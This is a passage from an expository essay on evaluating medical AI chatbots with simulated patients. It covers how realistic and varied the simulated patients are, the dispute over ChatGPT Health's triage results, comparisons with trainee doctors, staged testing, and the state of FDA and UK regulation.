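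The best evidence of realism comes from Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*. They analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They built a simulator with separate settings for clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style, so in principle a tester can make a simulated patient more frightened without changing the illness or making the answers vaguer.

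Fifteen people tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time. If half the conversations were real, someone who recognised one in ten and guessed the rest would be expected to get the same score. The simulator therefore comes close to meeting the realism standard, at least for text.

This test can't show that the simulated patients are varied, because a simulator that produces only one typical patient might do equally well. Starting from real conversations makes variety more likely, but graders who judge single conversations can't tell whether anxious or evasive patients appear too often.

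Matos and colleagues also used five personae to test how four language models judged urgency, across 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded. Communication style significantly changed the triage results. This is evidence of a weakness in the models, but it doesn't meet the prediction standard. The team would also have to show that the advice real people get varies with those styles by a similar amount.

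Simulated psychiatric patients are also rated as highly realistic. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) built patients for testing diagnostic interviews, and three clinical psychologists gave them an average of 4.65 out of 5 for realistic conversation. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, two psychology experts interviewed the simulated patients directly, which is a harder test than reading transcripts. They rated authenticity at 3.47 out of 5 when the model worked from a raw clinical case and 4.50 when it had a detailed character profile. With the profiles, the experts' first diagnosis was the intended one in 29 of 30 interviews. This confirms that the patients conveyed the facts of their cases, but it may also mean that they were unusually clear examples of their disorders.

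### Why simulated patients are too alike

*PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients with depression, notes that evaluations typically report an average score but not the spread of behaviour. *The Average Patient* (2026) measures the spread, mainly with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Patients rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Two people can both score 15 with different symptoms. For example, one might sleep badly and have lost interest in things, while the other feels worthless and can't concentrate.

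Seventeen language models filled in the questionnaire as patients. Their answers were compared with those of real respondents who had the same total score, so differences in overall severity can't explain the results. At scores from 15 to 24, the responses of two real people differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two responses from the same model. Real respondents answered "not at all" 10% to 15% of the time, and the models at most 4.5%. Nearly every simulated patient had all of the first eight symptoms, compared with about half of the real people. Across eight questionnaires, which also covered anxiety, trauma and eating disorders, people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models' answers.

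People who pretend to be ill deny symptoms more realistically than language models do. In one study, researchers told uninjured students to fake post-traumatic symptoms for a tuition discount. The fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same scores. For models playing injured students, this ratio was never above 0.37. This is a small reason to expect more natural symptom patterns from human actors than from language models, although the students were not trained actors.

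*The Average Patient* explains the sameness with a limit from information theory:

variety of the answers ≤ information in the persona + randomness of each answer

A persona that names only one of four severities contains at most 2 bits of information, enough to distinguish four kinds of patient. The models add little randomness, because they tend to give each symptom the level typical of the stated severity. Similarly, each of the 37 personas in Kyung and colleagues' simulator contains at most about 5.2 bits about behaviour, although each patient's medical record adds information about the illness.

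The models make little use of longer descriptions, even though these should help. The descriptions of 400 therapy clients from CACTUS, a published simulator, contain up to 8.6 bits of information, enough for every client to answer differently. Only 43% to 68% of the models' sets of answers were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real respondents. The table shows the median results for seven models. Its last column is the chance that a simple statistical classifier, given one simulated and one real set of answers, picks out the simulated one, so 50% is guessing.

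| Instructions to the model | Variety, as a share of real variety | Chance of picking out the simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| One line naming the severity | 16% | 81% |
| The same, plus a statement that people differ | 29% | 84% |
| The same, plus a biography | 23% | 80% |
| A target score instead of a severity | 35% | 69% |
| A target score and five real people's answers | 48% | 68% |
| 12 personas from TalkDep, a depression simulator | 41% | 86% |
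| 400 client descriptions from CACTUS | 39% | 88% |

The published personas produced more variety than the one-line instruction but were easier to tell from real people, so some of that variety was unrealistic. Larger models and extended reasoning did not solve the problem, and no configuration produced more than 57% of the variety found in real people. Adding random noise also failed, because symptoms then no longer occurred together as they do in real people.

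The most successful remedy was to give the model a real person's questionnaire answers and ask it only to put them into words. In interviews, this restored half to two thirds of the variety in the original answers.

If simulated patients are too alike, a test may not distinguish an agent that listens to them from one that doesn't. *The Average Patient* describes an AI agent that interviews patients and rates their symptoms. Patients with real profiles lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms on average, and the agent was right about whether a symptom was present 96% to 98% of the time. An agent that ignored the patient and reported every symptom would have scored 81%. But patients with only a severity label had almost every symptom, so the two agents would score about the same.

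Too little variety can also make a system look worse than it is. The agent put 42% to 61% of patients with real profiles in the correct severity band, but only 20% to 26% of those with a severity label. The labelled patients overstated their illness. For example, when the prompt described them as mildly depressed, the models' median score was 12, although the mild band ends at 9.

Simulators for general medicine should have less trouble with symptoms, because the case file lists which ones the patient has. Behaviour may be harder to simulate. Calling a patient "anxious" or "distrustful" in a prompt is like calling the depression "moderate", and the model may well portray the same average anxious person each time. Nobody seems to have measured this in diagnostic consultations.

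Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulated users match real people who use chatbots for coding and writing, in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They had a language model describe how each user behaved, sorted the descriptions into 500 groups, and compared how real and simulated users were spread across them. On a scale where 0 means an identical spread, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best of 24 simulators, differed from real users by 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. Most simulators reproduced people's requests fairly well but not their style of communication.

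When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text instead, every simulator looked close to real users because the simulators and the users discussed the same subjects in similar words. Human graders might also mistake this similarity for realism.

Simulated patients may also be too good at understanding what they read. *AI Personas Fail to Predict Real Patient Confusion* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a comparison of four models with 99 people who answered questions about hospital discharge summaries. The models matched well-educated readers better than less educated ones, and chose "I don't know" far less often than people did. A test with such simulated patients would underestimate how often users misunderstand a correct diagnosis.

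Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, found that simulated patients were realistic as individual cases but not as populations. Four models answered a depression questionnaire 28,800 times as simulated patients from 120 demographic groups. Of the cases with raised scores, 97.3% met a formal rule for diagnosing depression. But 18.2% of all simulated patients reached the score at which treatment is usually considered, compared with 7.5% of American adults.

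### How many of each kind to include

A tester who can simulate every kind of patient still has to decide how many of each to include. An average over five personae in equal numbers is the accuracy for a clinic where each makes up a fifth of the patients, and probably no clinic has that mix. For example, half of the simulated patients behind Keough's racial and income averages were transgender, compared with under 1% of American adults. Including them raised those averages by 1.2 to 1.8 points on a 24-point scale. Keough could correct for this because population figures exist, but there are no comparable figures for patients who hide their drinking or insist on their own diagnosis.

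Misjudging how common each type of patient is matters only if accuracy differs between types. In *MedDialBench*, accuracy was 22 points lower with patients who fabricated information. If testers overestimated the share of these patients by 10 percentage points and underestimated the share of cooperative patients by the same amount, their estimate of accuracy in real use would be 2.2 points too low. The same mistake about vague speakers would hardly change the estimate. Testers should therefore put most effort into estimating how common the behaviours that lower accuracy most are, although these are the hardest to observe.

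A clinician could estimate how often real users leave things out or get them wrong by interviewing a random sample of users after their chats and checking their medical records. If about 10% of users had fabricated something, a sample of 300 would give a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

Chat logs are a cheaper source, and checking simulated users against them, as Mittal and colleagues did, protects well against stereotypes. But logs contain only people who used the service, so they leave out people who can't type, have no phone or distrust chatbots.

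People who give up early leave only short, unfinished conversations, which researchers often discard. In the human part of *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, 143 people registered, 113 finished or reached a safety stop, and 101 remained after exclusions, which included a minimum of six replies. *KnowSim* (2026), which simulates people who learn from an AI assistant, uses data only from participants who completed all three sessions. Mehri and colleagues' conversation logs were only in English. Each filter is reasonable by itself, but together they remove impatient and confused people and those who speak other languages. If people leave because the chatbot serves them badly, a simulator built from the remaining conversations will make the chatbot look better than it is.

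Privacy makes it harder to check whether simulated patients represent real ones. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with actors because real patients' conversations are often difficult to obtain. Actors are a useful reference for medical training, but a simulator could match them perfectly and still differ from real patients in the same ways the actors do. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* provides its code and much of its data, but not its participants' conversations, which probably had to stay private.

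Mehri and colleagues' method partly solves this problem, because the comparison requires only the share of conversations in each behaviour group. A company could publish those shares and keep the transcripts private, as long as it merged any group small enough to identify someone into a larger one.

### When related models play every part

Tests often use the same model, or models from the same company, as patient, doctor and judge. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, GPT-5.6 Terra played the simulated patients, interviewed them and made the diagnoses in the main test. A patient model may describe an illness in the same phrases that a related doctor model associates with it. If both have learned the same error about a disease, a related judge model may share it and mark the wrong diagnosis as right.

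Suppose each of the three models is wrong about 10% of diseases. All three will be wrong about the same 0.1% of diseases if their errors are independent, but the same 10% if they all learned the same errors.

Shin and colleagues ran their test twice, with a different model as both patient and judge each time. Each run covered 345 patients.

| Doctor model | Accuracy when GPT-5.6 Terra plays patient and judge | Accuracy when Gemini 3.1 Pro plays patient and judge |
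|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.1% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.4% | 45.8% |

GPT-5.4 scored higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash with the OpenAI patient but lower with the Google patient. It was the only one of the five doctor models that did worse with the Google patient than with the OpenAI patient. The difference is about 15 patients, so it may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 came first both times, and Tang and colleagues' ranking of doctor models also hardly changed when they used patients from three companies. Shared errors may therefore matter most when two systems perform similarly.

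Using another company's model as the patient helps only if it behaves differently. Mehri and colleagues found that most of their simulators behaved similarly, but a mixture of two that differed in complementary ways was closer to real users than either was alone.

Models used as judges need the same precaution. *PatientHub* (2026), a toolkit for building simulated patients, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge patients played by GPT-4o, because models tend to favour their own output. It also cites earlier work in which model judges' fidelity scores correlated only weakly, or even negatively, with experts' scores. In Shin and colleagues' study, the judge model's rating for conversation realism exactly matched the experts' rating 76% of the time, but this is weak evidence of the judge's reliability because nearly all the ratings were close to the maximum.

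### A study that would test prediction

The simulated participants in Bean and colleagues' trial did not meet the prediction standard, since they outscored real people and their results at best weakly predicted which vignettes people found hard. In a larger comparison outside medicine, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service problems to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more details at once and rarely complained.

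The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions. A simulator's average could therefore match the human one for the wrong reason. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers also told a simulator to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits became more like theirs, but its results moved further from the human ones.

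Whether simulated patients represent real ones needs to be studied in medicine specifically. Patwardhan (2026), which evaluates an AI symptom checker on synthetic cases, calls for a follow-up with actual users before wider clinical use. If the researchers also ran matching simulations, the follow-up would test whether results with simulated patients predict results with real ones.

The study could recruit about 1,200 people with new health complaints through doctors' patient lists, so it isn't limited to people who already use chatbots. Staff would help those who can't type, and phone anyone who gave up and ask why. Each person would consult one of four doctor models, chosen at random, while a physician watched for emergencies. A second physician who had not seen the chat would then examine the patient and decide the diagnosis and how urgent the case was. This physician would also write the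 case file, noting which facts the patient volunteered and which came out only after questions.

A separate team, without access to the chats or results, would run two sets of simulated patients from these case files, one cooperative and one varied, with the same four doctor models. The team would publish its predictions before anyone analysed the human results. It would have to build the simulator from other people's conversations, because a simulator built from the participants' chats could reproduce their words. It would also need to run each case several times, since Keough found that a third of simulated patients changed severity category between two runs of the same prompt.

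Consultations with simulated and human patients should be compared in the same medium. *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient* (Yanagita, 2026) compared 48 medical students' interviews with a human and a simulated patient. The students scored slightly higher with the human (23.9 compared with 22.7). But the simulated patient communicated by text and the human in person, so the difference may have little to do with how well the model played the patient.

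With 300 people for each doctor model and accuracy around 75%, the margin of error for the difference between two models would be about 7 percentage points. The researchers could then compare the simulated and human results on overall accuracy, the ranking of the doctor models, and the gaps between kinds of patient. A simulator that overestimated every model's accuracy by ten points could still help a clinic choose between models, but not estimate how many patients would get a wrong answer. If the varied simulated patients predicted the human results no better than the cooperative ones, simulating them would not be worth the extra work, at least for prediction.

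Some later tests could be smaller. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. At least one of the doctor models should have been trained on simulated patients, as Liévin and colleagues' was, because its score with simulated patients is the most likely to be too high.

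## The safety argument for testing with varied patients

Simulators have not yet met the prediction standard, so a good score with varied simulated patients can't establish that a system is safe. But the argument for testing with varied patients doesn't depend on simulators, because actors or members of the public could also play the patients. It has four premises:

1. Many users are not cooperative patients.
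2. Some differences between patients change the diagnosis or the triage level, even when the illness is the same.
3. A tester can't work out the size of that change from the score with cooperative patients.
4. When people consult an AI at home, no clinician checks the answer before they act on it.

If all four are true, a developer who claims that a system is safe for a population needs results from patients who vary as that population does. Without those results, the system might still be safe, but the developer would have no good grounds for claiming so.

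### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot tells fewer than 1% of British adults with a medical emergency to wait. The table lists the evidence the developer could give for each premise and the evidence that exists now.

| Premise | Evidence to attach | What exists now |
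|---|---|---|
| Many users are not cooperative | Interviews and record checks with a random sample of users | Surveys about whole lifetimes, and chat logs that can't reveal omissions |
| Patient variation changes the answer | Accuracy for each kind of patient on the same case files | Strong evidence for false information, mixed evidence for unclear speech |
| The cooperative score doesn't predict the change | Results for several systems with both cooperative and varied patients | Different losses for different systems, and some changes of ranking |
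| No clinician catches the error | Records of where people use the system and what they did afterwards | Usage figures, but little about what people did |

The first premise is hard to doubt as long as it says only "many", even though nobody knows the actual rates.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) provides an example for the second premise. Given an account of a patient with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 runs, but it showed the banner in none when normal laboratory results were added to the same account. The patient was in just as much danger, and real patients differ in whether they paste in their test results. Across seven such scenarios, each with and without measurements, the banner appeared at least once in only four of the 14 versions.

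The loss varies too much between systems for a developer to get round the third premise by applying a standard discount, such as taking ten points off every cooperative score. With patients who favoured a wrong diagnosis, the loss ranged from 2 points to 39, and in *MedDialBench* patients who made things up reversed the ranking of two leading models. Researchers may eventually find a way to predict the loss, but they would first need to test enough systems with varied patients.

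Whether the fourth premise is true depends on the setting. It was false at the Boston clinic, where a physician watched every chat. It is mostly true of chatbots at home, although a relative may step in or the user may ignore the advice. According to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026), OpenAI reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT a health question every day. If one in 1,000 of them had an emergency, that would be 40,000 people a day. Under-triaging 1% of them would affect 400 people, and under-triaging 5% would affect 2,000.

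One of the journal's reviewers doubted that emergencies matter so much here, since people in danger are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the service is free at all hours and accepts urgent questions. They could have added that the people at risk are those who can't tell they are having an emergency, since people who already know don't need triage.

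A developer can also satisfy this argument by claiming a narrower use for its tool. A tool that only nurses can open needs to be tested with nurses rather than frightened patients. This works only if the product enforces the limit. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but a user with chest pain can still ask it a question and get an answer.

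### When the test makes the AI look worse than it is

An unrealistic test can understate reliability as well as overstate it. A poor score may then reflect flaws in the test more than flaws in the system, and adding difficult patients could make the distortion worse. The best-documented example is a 2026 dispute over ChatGPT Health.

OpenAI launched the service on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, tested it from 9 to 11 January. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version contained only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood test results and vital signs. Three physicians independently chose the right level of urgency from four options: monitor at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). For half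 of the versions, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

The team presented each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions combined two races and two genders, with or without a barrier to care, and with or without a friend or relative who played the symptoms down. In every prompt, the team told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, state its confidence, and choose one letter, even if it would normally ask a question.

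News coverage reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. This figure comes from 33 of 64 responses, and the 64 cover only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a patient with a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In all 33 of these responses, it chose C instead of D.

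As another reviewer pointed out, changing the patient's race or gender hardly affected the answers, so the 16 conditions were not 16 separate tests. During the review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. The under-triage rate across both sets is 17%, but the second set dates from late January, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

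In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the share of responses that differed from the baseline rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a relative played down the symptoms, an odds ratio of 11.7. But only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and 3 of the 480 responses fell below the lowest acceptable level. Where only one answer was right and the patient needed care within two days, under-triage was less common with the reassuring relative (13.4% compared with 17.9%), but this difference could be due to chance. A relative's opinion can therefore change borderline advice, but this experiment doesn't show that it causes missed emergencies.

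Reviewers also objected that no real patient writes like the prompts and that forcing the model to choose a lettered answer prevents it from hedging. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so errors with real users would probably be at least as common. OpenAI, however, said in a statement quoted by Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect typical use and that the company continuously updates the model.

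Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the format caused the triage failures. In their first experiment, five models judged 17 scenarios both in the letter format and as messages a patient might write, which the models answered freely. Accuracy was 63.6% with the letter format and 70.1% with the free answers.

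On an asthma case, the answer format strongly affected three of the models. When they answered freely, all three recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 runs. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

This experiment also had serious limits. Language models wrote the scenarios under a physician's direction, and the diabetic patient was much more obviously ill than the one in the original study. The free-answer condition also removed the instructions that came before the message, so the letter was not the only change. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used other models because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia.

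When the researchers repeated the test for a later version of the paper, with the original 60 vignettes and six models, the overall result reversed. A second physician checked that the patient-style rewrites kept the same facts and urgency.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
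| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free answers now did slightly worse than letters, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation fixes triage failures. They also changed the paper's title, which originally said that format and "not model capability" drives the failures.

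The 50% in the third row includes advice that many doctors would accept, though it looks like the original headline figure. Two judge models gave each free-text answer a letter based on its main recommendation, ignoring any conditions. For the diabetic patient without test results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't get them. The judges often scored this as C. Every answer they counted as under-triage on these four vignettes was a C.

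About 60% of all free answers contained a condition of this kind, and 37% asked the patient something. In real use, the patient would reply and the advice might change. The experiment stopped after the first answer, so it can't show whether the final advice would have been safe. It also can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in the scoring, because the models wrote a new answer for each format.

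Some of the disagreement is about medicine. The physician who reviewed a sample of difficult answers disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately, and rated 20 of 23 answers as safe. But this was one doctor reviewing a small sample, whereas the three physicians who set the original levels agreed closely with one another.

If those three were right, at least one of ChatGPT Health's failures is hard to attribute to the format. When the asthma vignette included measurements, including a raised carbon dioxide level, ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of 16 responses. Given the same vignette in the same letter format, the six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. They were given only the version without a relative or a barrier to care, but ChatGPT Health chose C for that version too. According to the study log, the service ran on a small model,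 GPT-5 mini, which may explain the difference.

The objection is therefore correct about some tests, but it doesn't favour testing with cooperative patients. The ChatGPT Health vignettes were accurate, complete and clearly organised. They were unrealistic because the model couldn't ask questions and had to reduce its advice to a single letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's replies in advance, so that the model being tested can ask questions without a second language model playing the patient. The script could also include a patient who forgets to mention the inhaler or gives the wrong date.

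### Whether doctors cope any better

Doctors also make more mistakes with difficult patients, so it would be unfair to demand that an AI make none. Two experiments on trainee doctors in the Netherlands measured this effect using written vignettes. Each vignette had two versions with the same medical facts, one with a neutral patient and one with a difficult patient.

Schmidt, van Gog and colleagues (2017), in *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis?*, gave six cases to 63 trainees in family medicine. Their diagnoses scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with neutral patients and 0.54 with difficult ones. According to Management in Practice, the difficult patients were aggressive or demanding, questioned the doctor's competence, ignored advice or acted utterly helpless. It reports that this behaviour made a wrong diagnosis 42% more likely in complex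 cases but 6% more likely in simple ones.

The second experiment suggests why. In *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede and colleagues (2016) gave eight cases to 74 trainees in internal medicine, whose average diagnostic score fell from 0.51 to 0.41 when the patient was difficult. They later remembered slightly fewer medical findings from the difficult patients' cases than from the others (29.8% compared with 32.5%), but many more behaviours (25.5% compared with 17.9%). They spent the same amount of time on both kinds of patient. Mamede and colleagues think that coping with the behaviour used up some of the attention the trainees needed for the diagnosis.

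Medical Xpress (2016) reported that an editorial published with the two experiments proposed computer-assisted diagnosis as a remedy, along with checklists and more reflection. A computer doesn't take offence, so one might expect a patient's behaviour not to affect its diagnosis. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, later gave the same vignettes to two versions of ChatGPT, both now very old.

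| Experiment | Patient | Trainee doctors | ChatGPT 4.0 | ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine, six cases | Neutral | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | Difficult | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Internal medicine, eight cases | Neutral | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| | Difficult | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

ChatGPT 4.0 seems to have lost more accuracy than the doctors did, but each of its drops amounts to one more wrong case out of six or eight. The study's more widely quoted figures, an average drop of 21% for ChatGPT 4.0 and 12% for the doctors, also include a third experiment, which tested misleading medical details, such as a father with a stomach ulcer, rather than difficult behaviour. The results suggest that old chatbots were affected too, but 14 cases are too few to show whether they were affected more or less than trainees.

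These experiments also cover only part of patient variation. Every doctor received all the facts in writing, so the results don't show how well doctors notice that a patient has left something out. A fair comparison would give the AI and both experienced and trainee doctors the same patients, including some who withhold or misstate facts, and let them all ask questions in the same medium. It would also report accuracy with each kind of patient, not just the drop between them, because a system that falls from 90% to 75% is still more accurate than a doctor who falls from 70% to 65%.

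The AI should also be compared with whatever it would replace. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and order tests, so a comparison by text chat alone takes away most of the doctor's usual tools. That is reasonable if the AI would replace a telephone consultation, but not if it would replace a clinic visit. For someone who would otherwise have searched the internet, the AI should be compared with a search engine, as in the Oxford trial.

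Even if an AI made as many errors as doctors do, the errors could be distributed differently. Doctors have different weaknesses, so a patient whom one doctor misunderstands may do better with another. If a chatbot misinterprets a certain way of describing chest pain, it will probably do so for everyone who describes it that way. This is a reason to look for such failures before release.

### A safe answer to a false account

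Suppose a man with a blood clot in his lung falsely says that his chest pain started this morning and that he hasn't travelled. Nobody could reliably diagnose the clot from what he says, so it may seem pointless to mark an AI down for missing it.

A doctor in a clinic can also count the patient's breaths, measure his oxygen level and notice that one calf is swollen. An AI chat has only his account, unless he connects it to other information. Even without the right diagnosis, the AI can give him what he needs by saying that the cause is unclear and that new chest pain needs urgent assessment. A test with false accounts should therefore score the safety of the advice separately from the diagnosis, and compare the advice with what doctors say after hearing the same account.

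Medical records could expose some false statements. ChatGPT Health lets users upload their records and connect data from fitness apps. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added measurements to their vignettes, accuracy on the cases with one right answer rose from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the improvement was among patients who could safely stay at home. ChatGPT Health overestimated the urgency of 95% of these cases without measurements and 34% with them. It under-triaged the two emergencies slightly more often with measurements (56% compared with 47%), though the difference could be due to chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that normal readings led the model to underestimate the danger, and the missing crisis banner fits that explanation. Developers have to check that records don't introduce new errors while reducing others.

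An AI could also say how sure it is, so that users know when to get a second opinion, but current models do this poorly. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots missed 23 emergencies and stated high confidence every time. They stated high confidence in about 96% of all their answers, so the ratings were nearly useless. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and even that small gap disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared responses to the same vignette. AMIE's confidence was no better a guide in Boston. The chatbots in the two triage tests had a full and accurate account, so there is little reason to expect better warnings when the account is false.

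When a patient's story is doubtful, referral is the most dependable response but also the easiest to overuse. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage anybody, but it would be useless, and expensive for people without insurance. ChatGPT Health already told 65% of the patients who could stay at home to see a doctor. A safety case should therefore report both under-triage and over-triage for each kind of patient. Conditional advice, such as going to hospital if the pain returns, deserves credit only if users understand the condition and act on it.

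### Testing on people at once, or not waiting at all

Sumant Ranji, a patient safety specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test for AI consultation systems is how they perform in real triage. That is right about the final test, but it leaves open whether developers should start with real patients or test first with simulated ones, even if those are an imperfect substitute.

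Starting with real patients would expose them to failures that a few hours of simulation could have found. It would also produce little evidence about emergencies. If 1% of participants had an emergency, a trial would have to recruit 30,000 people to observe 300 emergencies, the number needed to support a 1% upper bound on the error rate if no errors occur. A clinician would have to watch every conversation. For rare dangers, written cases, actors and simulated patients will probably remain the main source of evidence before release.

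A simulated screen can be wrong in two ways. It may pass a system that later fails with people, for example because the simulated patients were too helpful or too alike. This does limited harm if passing earns the system only a supervised trial. The screen may also fail a system that would have done well, as a forced letter did with three models in the asthma case. Clinicians should read the failed conversations before anyone decides that the system is at fault. A reasonable order would be:

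1. Simulated patients, both cooperative and varied, with the same case files. The developer fixes any repeated failure on an emergency before people use the system.
2. Laypeople or actors with written cases. Nobody is ill, and testers can ask participants what they concluded from the advice.
3. Real patients, with a clinician who can stop the conversation and who checks the advice before the patient leaves.
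4. A limited release, in which researchers follow up a random sample of users, including those who gave up.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a shorter testing sequence for medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Katten, a device would first be tested on standardised benchmarks and then undergo "clinical confirmation" in a real or simulated clinical evaluation. "Simulated" could mean that either actors or language models play the patients. If a developer could complete both stages with language models alone, the first people to use the device would be real patients.

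A different objection is that testing takes time, and people without a doctor need help now. Business groups make a version of this argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) says that these devices could expand care in underserved communities, and warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. This concern is valid, because if an AI would prevent more deaths than it causes, every month that testing delays its use leads to more deaths.

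The tests are meant to show whether it would do so. In the Oxford trial, chatbot users did no better than people who used their normal methods. People without a doctor also have the fewest chances to find out that the advice was wrong, but they lose the most if a good system arrives late. The argument for access is therefore strongest for systems that have already done well with people like them.

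The first stages don't have to take long. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected their 960 main responses in three days, with five people typing prompts into a website. OpenAI could have run the same test before launch with little or no delay. A developer can also release low-risk functions first. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists several that chatbots handle usefully, including translating medical jargon and preparing questions for an appointment. A mistake in a list of questions does much less harm than telling someone having an asthma attack to wait until tomorrow.

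Supervised trials take longer, and the tradeoff is harder to judge for them. Consumer chatbots are already in use, so the choice is usually whether to study what happens. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who was not involved in the ChatGPT Health study, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that independent evaluation of such systems should be routine.

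### What regulators require

As of December 2026, regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union do not appear to require tests with patients who withhold, misstate or badly describe their symptoms. The rules for medical devices may not apply to a general chatbot. In all three places, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose, so a company has a reason to say that its chatbot is not for diagnosis.

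MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools multiply. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The FDA stresses that the paper is not draft or final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect from developers.

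The FDA's discussion paper proposes to rate risk by how independently the software acts, from giving information to taking action by itself, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that tells people whether to go to hospital would presumably rate high on potential harm. However, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, notes that the discussion paper doesn't specify how much testing each level of risk would require. The discussion paper also leaves open which functions count as devices. Formal guidance could be years away.

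The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. For uncertainty about patient variation, such monitoring would work only if the maker also contacted users later or linked their chats to medical records, because chat logs alone don't show what users left out.

The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. If the FDA agrees, developers would have a stronger reason to test with varied patients, since they could no longer expect doctors to answer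 for the errors.

In the United Kingdom, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require manufacturers to show that their devices perform as intended. In 2021, the country's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that the participants and data in clinical studies should represent the intended patients. The principles are not binding, and a developer could satisfy this one by recruiting the right mix of ages and ethnic groups, regardless of how clearly those participants described their symptoms.

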